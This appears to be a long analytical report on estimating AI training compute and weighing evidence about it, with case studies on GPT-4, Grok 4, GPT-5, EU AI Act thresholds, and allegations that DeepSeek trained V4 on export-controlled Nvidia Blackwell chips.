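A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

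training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this method to an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI writes in *Estimation* that it prefers this method when it has the numbers, because the method needs no assumption about how efficiently the chips ran.

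A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula therefore counts only the parameters active for each token. Using the full count can make a run look several times larger than it was.

### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

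Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster could perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. At 30% utilization the run performs about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% about 3.8 × 10^26.

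The peak speed has to match the number format that the developer used. An H100 is rated twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the H100-equivalent is based on the 8-bit rating. An analyst who uses that rating for a 16-bit run therefore doubles the estimate.

The size of a training run can also be estimated from its cost instead of its chip count, since chip rental prices are fairly well known. The American developer Anthropic suggested that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

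### Working back from test scores

If a developer has disclosed neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median.

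Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known figure for one model at a time. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

The method also overestimates the size of newer models, because developers learn to get better scores from the same amount of computing. It can also underestimate size. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was not judged markedly better than smaller rivals despite its enormous training run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so its scores would probably understate its size. Epoch AI does not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which do extra computing each time they answer.

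Epoch AI estimated from GPT-4.5's test scores that OpenAI used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. For a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 30–50% utilization, that hardware would have performed between 9.2 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low end is above the estimate from test scores. The hardware estimate deserves more weight, because Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. GPT-4.5 therefore probably passed 10^26 FLOP, although its entry in the list of large models is below that.

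### What the confidence bands mean

Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to the records in its database. Each stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | True value within a factor of | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10 | Some important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 | Almost every input is a credible guess |

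The model MedBERT is an example of how a record can drop from the first label to the second. Its developers reported one week of training on one chip, but not the number format or whether they had used the chip's specialised circuits. Epoch AI notes that these details could change the estimate of training compute by a factor of four.

The factors apply in both directions, so a speculative figure of 10^25 could be anything from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. The label describes the most uncertain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests.

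If a company reports its chips, days and utilization, Epoch AI rates the result "Confident", whether or not anyone outside the company has checked them. So a narrow band is not evidence that the developer told the truth. In the terms of the Admiralty code, the band reflects how complete the information is more than how reliable the source is.

### GPT-4: several voices and perhaps one leak

The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI calls this estimate speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. Those reports appeared over a few weeks in the summer of 2023.

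On 19 June Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing search engine, hinted that GPT-4 was a combination of smaller models, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. A day later George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, said GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming tool PyTorch who worked at Meta, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that such information was "passed around". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes the exchange.

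On 10 July Patel and Wong (2023) published a much fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, for paying subscribers of SemiAnalysis. Its free portion credits "many sources". The details soon leaked on Twitter. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts of roughly 111 billion each, with two experts handling each token, and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million. *GPT-4’s details are leaked*, a repost of the leak, also lists about 55 billion parameters that all tokens share.

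These numbers give 277 billion active parameters (2 × 111 billion + 55 billion) and about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute (6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion). This is within 5% of Epoch AI's figure, which came from the hardware method. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times too high.

That agreement would be strong corroboration if the inputs had separate origins, but they may not. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the second-hand reports of the chips and training time came from the same people who supplied the parameter and token counts. The cost figure may not be independent either. At 30–50% utilization, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take 39 to 65 million A100-hours, so $63 million implies $0.97 to $1.62 an hour. That is believable for a chip one generation older than the H100, which rents for about $2 an hour. The leaked numbers are consistent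 with each other, but they would be whether they were genuine or somebody had calculated some of them from the others.

The three June statements support the mixture-of-experts claim but are little evidence of the size of the run, because none of them, as reported, gave the number of tokens, chips or days. Chintala described his own knowledge as hearsay. Hotz's eight models of 220 billion parameters and the later 16 experts of 111 billion both total nearly 1.8 trillion, which could be the result of a rumour that changed as people repeated it, or of two sources who each knew part of the truth. Parakhin was the best placed to know, since Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, but his hint concerned the model's design.

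Inflection AI, an American developer, later said that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 that Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0 × 10^25. If that correction and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth more than the usual estimate. But Inflection did not train GPT-4 and may have based the 40% on a public estimate.

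The figure of 2 × 10^25 is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but nobody has independently confirmed it. Its largest weakness is that the estimates behind it share an origin, and repeating the calculation cannot fix that.

### Grok 4: a company's multiples

Grok 4's developer said a great deal about the model's training but never gave the total compute. In a July 2026 copy of its findings summary, Epoch AI puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls the run the largest known.

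xAI said in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for correct answers. xAI also claimed "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", without saying what it was comparing. At launch, it had published neither a model card (the document in which developers usually describe a model) nor an account of how it built the model, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

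Musk said that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", R&D World reported. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, relayed a narrower claim, that xAI had used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. If reinforcement learning had taken 5% of Grok 3's compute, that increase would add only 45% to Grok 3's total.

| Reading | FLOP |
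|---|---|
| 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 (3.0 × 10^25) | 3 × 10^27 |
| Twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26), if reinforcement learning matched pre-training | 9 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's published estimate | 5 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's 246 million H100-hours at 30–50% utilization | 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 |

Physical limits rule out the first reading. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 about five months later. In 150 days, 200,000 H100s at 50% utilization would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Adding all the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 3 brings the total to 1.7 × 10^27, far below what Musk's multiple implies. He may have meant reinforcement learning alone, or counted efficiency gains as extra compute, since xAI also claimed that it had made training six times more efficient.

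The second reading is possible but probably too high. In reinforcement learning the model has to generate many answers, and memory limits how fast a chip can do that. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s producing text for one user from a trillion-parameter model would use under 5% of their arithmetic capacity. Training can process many answers at once and waste less, but the same chip-hours still yield fewer FLOP than in pre-training, so "pretraining scale" may describe time on the chips rather than FLOP.

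Epoch AI estimated the 246 million H100-hours from known details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague". At full speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching 5 × 10^26 requires 57% utilization, somewhat above Epoch AI's typical range. That excess is small compared with the uncertainty about the scale-up.

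xAI therefore supplied the size of the cluster, the multiples and, along with Musk, much of the information about Grok 3. The speed of the chip, the typical utilization and a check on the cluster size came from outsiders. SemiAnalysis counted roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips at the site, and the cooling equipment that others measured in Memphis is consistent with a cluster of about that size but doesn't establish the exact number. The answer depends just as much on how long xAI used those chips for Grok 4, and no outside evidence shows that.

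Epoch AI also estimated the cost, once from rental prices and once from the price of hardware and electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations began with the 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement checks the prices but not the size of the run.

### GPT-5 and the trend that broke

Extending a trend to estimate training compute that a developer hasn't disclosed can mislead. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, which would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The industry-wide trend of fivefold growth a year would have given about 1 × 10^27 FLOP.

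Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that both would have been wrong, because GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, which covers all the later stages, including reinforcement learning. New techniques then made post-training much more productive, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training could match $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and seems to have taken the quicker route with a smaller model.

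This argument is based on costs and incentives, and OpenAI has published no figure to check it against. It does fit a wider pattern, since most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because its research spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

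Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend and use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody appears to have published a documented estimate of the size of its training run or that of any other closed model from 2026. There are only informal guesses on forums. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses. These estimates put an upper limit on the compute any of them could have used to train one model, but a developer may use most of its chips for experiments and customers.

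Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If anything like that has happened, Grok 4's record probably reflects what developers have disclosed since its release more than what they have trained.

### Estimates against the 10^25 and 10^26 lines

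Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra has an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch AI labels "low-precision". With a tenfold band, the true value could lie anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, so the interval includes both legal thresholds. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chances of being above each line are as follows:

| Estimate | Band | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
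| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 31 | 64% | 23% |
| 5 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 10 | 87% | 31% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 3 | 99% | 15% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, if the band is tenfold) | 10 | over 99% | 87% |

The number for GPT-4 is probably too pessimistic, because the 31-fold band may reflect doubts about the model's parameters or data. Even so, an outside estimate can seldom show whether a model near a threshold crossed it. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes reached 10^25 and another 22 that it believes fell short, though it cannot rule out that they reached it.

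An outsider also has to know what to count. The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and the European Commission explains how it interprets this in its guidelines, which are not legally binding:

| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later training that updates the weights | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
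| Training earlier weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Training a parent model whose knowledge the developer distils into a smaller one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing for all 100. It does not have to count the computing used to train the model that wrote them. For EU purposes, this settles a question Epoch AI raised about GPT-5, whether a small model's total should include the training of the larger model that wrote its data.

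These rules count the computing used for Grok 4's reinforcement learning but not for GPT-5's experiments. An analyst who knows only a cluster's size and a run's dates cannot separate the two kinds of work, so a hardware estimate may include computing that the Commission would leave out. It may also miss computing the developer used to generate synthetic data elsewhere.

The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the planned total exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing the method. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, because later training could take the model over it. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%,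 which is much tighter than Epoch AI's best band. It can demand information and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Passing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut it with evidence such as test results, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This flexibility matters more now that developers can get the same performance from much less pre-training.

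Another company that modifies a model may take on the duties itself. Slaughter and May, a law firm, says the usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier can't know that figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Like an outside analyst, a firm that adapts somebody else's closed model may not know how much compute went into training it. The developer's notification to the Commission is unlikely to help either, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets in the information it receives.

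## DeepSeek: claims about its chips from papers, analysts and an unnamed official

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. For V3, its main model of December 2024, it also published how many chips it used and for how long, so outsiders can check far more about V3 than about GPT-4 or Grok 4. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Fortune (2026) attributes the shock to evidence that a developer could come close to the best American models on "a relatively tiny budget".

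Doubts about DeepSeek's account of V3 mostly concern how much computing the company used. The dispute over V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, is about whether the company used restricted Blackwell chips.

### The arithmetic of the V3 paper

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stated that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 as a version of the H100 that it could lawfully sell to China, until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek divided the chip time by stage and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

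| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These hours can be checked against the size of the training run. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula from the previous section gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, so at full speed the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the stated hours. Those hours therefore imply that DeepSeek achieved about 33% of the peak, within the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical.

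DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, at which the chip is twice as fast. Utilization would be only 17% of the 8-bit peak, so the right figure lies somewhere between 17% and twice that. This is a little low, so the stated hours are, if anything, more than a run of this size should need.

The check would catch some false claims. Even at the chips' peak speed, the training would have taken about 920,000 chip-hours, so DeepSeek could not have done it in 500,000. If the true total had been 10 million, the chips would have run at about 9% of peak, which is implausibly low for a team that worked so hard on efficiency.

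The check shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but they could still be false. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it trained on. If it had trained on three times as many tokens for three times as long and reported a third of each number, the calculated utilization would still be 33%.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating the number of tokens with a rule of thumb of 20 per parameter. That gives 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. The result depends heavily on applying the rule to all 671 billion parameters. Applying it to only the 37 billion active ones would give 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported.

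DeepSeek's V3 figures can look suspicious next to those for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the design of the models explains most of the gap if Meta used a similar amount of text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, gives 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama, 11 times as many as for V3. Llama is not a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through all 405 billion parameters, also about 11 times as many as each token passes through in V3.

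Later statements add less evidence than their number suggests. DeepSeek's own staff wrote *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which repeats the figure of 2,048 H800s. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, cited Nvidia records in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) quotes Nvidia's praise in those records for "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". DeepSeek had used almost exactly those words in its V3 paper a year earlier, so Nvidia's staff may have copied them.

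The rest of Nvidia's records could be more useful. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the letter describes extensive technical help from Nvidia, so Nvidia's engineers may have seen firsthand how DeepSeek's cluster performed. If their notes recorded the number of chips and the running time, that would be real corroboration.

### What $5.6 million left out

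DeepSeek wrote that its figure covered only the official training run and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", which are tests that remove or change one part of a model at a time. Later accounts often omitted this caveat. For example, PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives "the cost to train DeepSeek" as $6 million and compares it with the costs of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

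The $2 an hour is also an assumed rate, not a bill DeepSeek paid. If an H800 costs about $30,000, roughly what other Hopper chips fetched in the smuggling cases, buying 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million. Both figures can be right, since a company can use the same chips for many other runs.

Post-training accounts for just 5,000 chip-hours, or about two and a half hours on the cluster. DeepSeek also distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series, and the $5.6 million excludes that model's training. The European Commission's guidelines would exclude it too, so the omission is normal when measuring the size of a run, but it makes $5.6 million a poor guide to what the finished product cost. The 2,048 chips are the number DeepSeek said it used for one run, not a count of all the company's chips.

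### Smuggling allegations in December 2025

In December 2025, The Information reported on the model that became V4. Its sources said thousands of Blackwell chips had gone lawfully to data centres in Southeast Asia before dealers moved them to China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. PhoneArena puts the number at 2,000 to 2,300 and identifies the chips as B100s and B200s.

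The quantity is plausible. At 2.5 H100e per chip, 2,300 Blackwells come to at most 5,750 H100e, almost three times the V3 cluster but less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved into China. DeepSeek also had a motive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Many Chinese developers have the same motive, so it is weak evidence that DeepSeek obtained smuggled chips.

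Nvidia's spokesperson said the company had not seen "any substantiation" or received tips of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners. Nvidia disputed the supply route but did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwells, which DeepSeek could have obtained another way.

PhoneArena also reports, without naming a source, that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. DeepSeek did not respond to The Information, so the reported denial should count for little until someone finds its source.

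### An official who would not say how he or she knew

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) contains an answer to some of the six questions from the first section, but not all:

| Question | What the official told Reuters |
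|---|---|
| Do the chips exist? | Yes, DeepSeek has Blackwells |
| How many? | No figure |
| Who holds them? | DeepSeek, at its own data centre |
| Where are they? | "Likely" in Inner Mongolia |
| What for? | Training its newest model |
| Did somebody break the law? | No explicit finding, only that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China" |

The official declined to say how the government had received the information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters called the statement US government "confirmation" of the chips' use, which is too strong a word for a claim by one unnamed person who offered no evidence.

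The official's claim corroborates The Information's report only if the government learned about the chips independently. An intelligence agency may have discovered them itself, but the official may instead have heard about them from The Information's sources, or some of those sources may have been officials. On the Admiralty scale, the official would rate an F for reliability, since readers can't judge it, and the claim perhaps a 3, "possibly true".

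The official also said that DeepSeek's model had probably relied on distilling American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made that allegation, so at least that part of the briefing may have come from the companies.

Officials had reasons to talk about Blackwells then, because Washington was debating whether to let Chinese firms buy the less powerful H200. But the story could help either side of that debate. Saif Khan, a former White House official, took it as proof that China was short of chips and that H200 sales would be "a lifeline". The other side, which included Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling chips to China discourages rivals such as Huawei. An official's motive therefore doesn't help much in judging whether the claim was true.

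The story then spread without new evidence. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* credits Reuters and has no source of its own. Chris McGuire, another former official, told Reuters that Chinese companies were "brazenly violating" export controls, but he was reacting to the official's claim, not offering evidence for it.

### Why missing traces would prove nothing

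According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the official predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. The official also expected the company to say publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei chips.

If the official was right, DeepSeek's silence, a file without traces and a statement crediting Huawei would all be expected, so none of them would be strong evidence against the claim. Suppose an outsider would normally find traces of the chips 80% of the time. A file without traces would then appear 20% of the time if DeepSeek had used Blackwells and, say, 99% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.2, so finding no traces would lower a 50% probability that DeepSeek used Blackwells to 17%. If DeepSeek were going to remove the traces, however, a file without them might appear 90% of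 the time even if it had used Blackwells. The ratio would then be 0.91, and the probability would fall only to 48%.

The prediction could still be honest, since a government that had intercepted a company's plans might learn of the chips and the cover-up together. But a claim that comes with an explanation for missing evidence does not become more credible when no evidence is found. Finding a trace would still be strong evidence of Blackwell use, because a developer that had not used the chips would hardly ever produce one.

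### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released preview versions of V4 on 24 April 2026, a large model called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares their test scores with those of rival models. The company disclosed much less about its hardware than it had for V3. It did not specify whether it had used Nvidia chips for training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters.

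Hours after the release, Huawei said that its Ascend 950 systems could run V4 and that part of Flash's training had run on its chips. Huawei did not say which part, and as a supplier it wants this kind of publicity. Its statement fits pre-training on Nvidia chips followed by reinforcement learning on Ascends just as well as it fits the reverse, with pre-training on Ascends and reinforcement learning on Nvidia chips.

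Fortune went further and reported that DeepSeek itself "said it used" Ascend chips to train the model. But an analysis of AI hardware by Hugging Face, the site where developers publish open models, found that DeepSeek had not disclosed any Ascend training in its model cards or technical reports, although the press had widely reported such training. Shares in SMIC, which manufactures the Ascends, jumped 10% in Hong Kong as investors reacted to the Huawei connection.

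A forum user called nsoonhui quoted a sentence, supposedly from DeepSeek's V4 report, about testing a way of dividing the work among experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The user got the quotation from DeepSeek's chatbot and had not verified it, so it needs to be checked against the report itself. Even if genuine, the sentence is mainly about how fast a finished model answers. It would show that DeepSeek had both kinds of chip available, but not which kind it used to train V4.

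Huawei's early access to V4 is also weak evidence about training. Before the release, DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers several weeks to adapt their software to the model but did not do the same for Nvidia or AMD, two sources told Reuters. The extra time affects how well customers can run the model. The full title of *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) indicates that others have since post-trained the V4 models on Huawei hardware, so at least that stage is possible on Ascend chips.

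DeepSeek's silence modestly raises the probability that it used chips it preferred not to discuss, which could be smuggled chips in China or lawfully rented ones abroad. It had disclosed the chip type, count and hours for V3, and a company that had trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips would have had strong reason to publicize it. But Hugging Face found no public sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of leading models, so developers often say nothing for ordinary reasons.

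### A pattern in the weights

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs released *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers.

Before training starts, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers that depend on a starting value called a seed. A GPU splits this job among many parallel threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the counts:

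| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

In a simplified version, the first thread on both an H800 and a B200 fills position 1, but its next position is 270,337 on the H800 and 303,105 on the B200. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on different chips. Training changes most of these numbers, but some stay almost the same, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data.

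DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts to find the one that best reproduced the surviving numbers. With that many attempts, chance alone should produce a match of about 8 standard deviations. For each of the six models he linked to Blackwells, the strongest match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. A method that was wrong more than 12% of the time would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of getting all 24 right.

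V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese account, reports that a physical B300 reproduced 461 of 469 rows of weights that DePue had selected, 445 exactly, and that an H100 could not reproduce them. AMD's MI300X can imitate the Blackwell layout if its owner configures it unusually. DePue compared 377 values on which AMD and Nvidia chips produce slightly different results, and the weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

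The evidence for V4-Pro is weaker. The model matched the GB200 or GB300, but DePue did not confirm this on a physical chip and could not exclude AMD, though he considers it very unlikely. According to Soha, the public code did not yet include data for Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but they are unnamed and work for DeepSeek's competitors. Their anonymity and affiliations matter less for Flash, since anyone with the published weights and a rented B300 can rerun the test.

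The official's prediction of a cover-up was at least partly wrong, because a trace survived. DeepSeek may have removed other indicators, or may not have known about this one.

### What the fingerprint leaves open

The pattern identifies the chips on which DeepSeek created the starting weights, and a developer could train on different ones. But in all 24 test cases, the chips identified from the pattern matched the hardware the developer had named, so developers seem to rarely switch chip generations between the two steps. DeepSeek therefore likely did much of V4-Flash's training on Blackwells, though Huawei's claim to part of that training could still be true. Fernholz's headline, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, omits this uncertainty, but Fernholz writes in the article that the developers may not have used Nvidia chips throughout.

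The match also supports only part of The Information's account. Its sources described eight-chip servers with B100s and B200s, which fits Flash. Pro began on the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72. DeepSeek may have had another source in China or rented racks abroad.

Unemployment Labs estimated the number of Blackwells used for each run by dividing the training compute by the speed of the chips. It got 1,000 to 1,500 for Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for Pro, with outer ranges of 250 to 4,500 and 750 to 6,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers were not confident in their counts. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports about 12,000 GPUs for five Chinese training runs, but the best estimates in Unemployment Labs' table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250.

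The same formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek reported, but it relies on DeepSeek's own token count. The pattern in V3's weights is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what DeepSeek reported. It matches Hopper chips, which DeepSeek said it used. But it can't distinguish an H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, from an H100, which it could not, so it can't show whether V3's chips were lawful.

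The weights don't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells in another country, which US rules largely permitted until 16 November 2026. The claim that the chips were in China still rests on The Information's sources and the official, whose accounts may have the same origin. Prosecutors have not publicly identified DeepSeek as a recipient in any of the US cases described above.

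The official's record has improved, though, and so has the record of American officials generally. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with GB300s, according to Barik. DePue later found the GB200 or GB300 pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3. For both companies, technical evidence later supported what officials had claimed about the generation of chip. That is a reason to take their claims about the chips' location more seriously too, but only a modest one, since an agency can know which chips a company uses without knowing where they are.

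### What would settle it

To check the chip claims, an outside group could repeat DePue's test for V4-Pro on a physical GB200 and run the AMD comparison. DeepSeek could also publish the hours and hardware for each training stage, as it did for V3. Huawei would then have to say which stage its claim refers to.

Establishing where DeepSeek trained Flash requires other records. If DeepSeek rented chips abroad, a foreign cloud company should have invoices. Unemployment Labs assumed that training Flash took six to eight weeks, so 1,000 to 1,500 chips would amount to roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million chip-hours. A genuine invoice of about that size, from the months before April 2026, would largely refute the claim that DeepSeek trained Flash in Inner Mongolia.

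If the chips were in China, the best evidence would be serial numbers like those in the Shanghai loan filings, but DeepSeek may never have borrowed against its hardware. Satellite images would be of little help because, by the method in the data-centre section, 2,300 Blackwells need only about 5 MW of IT power, less than 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

The US government may already have the answer. If it prosecuted a supplier, it would have to present shipping records or messages that defence lawyers could challenge. The records could show who sold the chips and whether anyone had a licence. Even without a trial, officials could say whether they relied on an intercept, an informant, a customs record or The Information's report.

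## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya: a UN report and the claim of an autonomous attack

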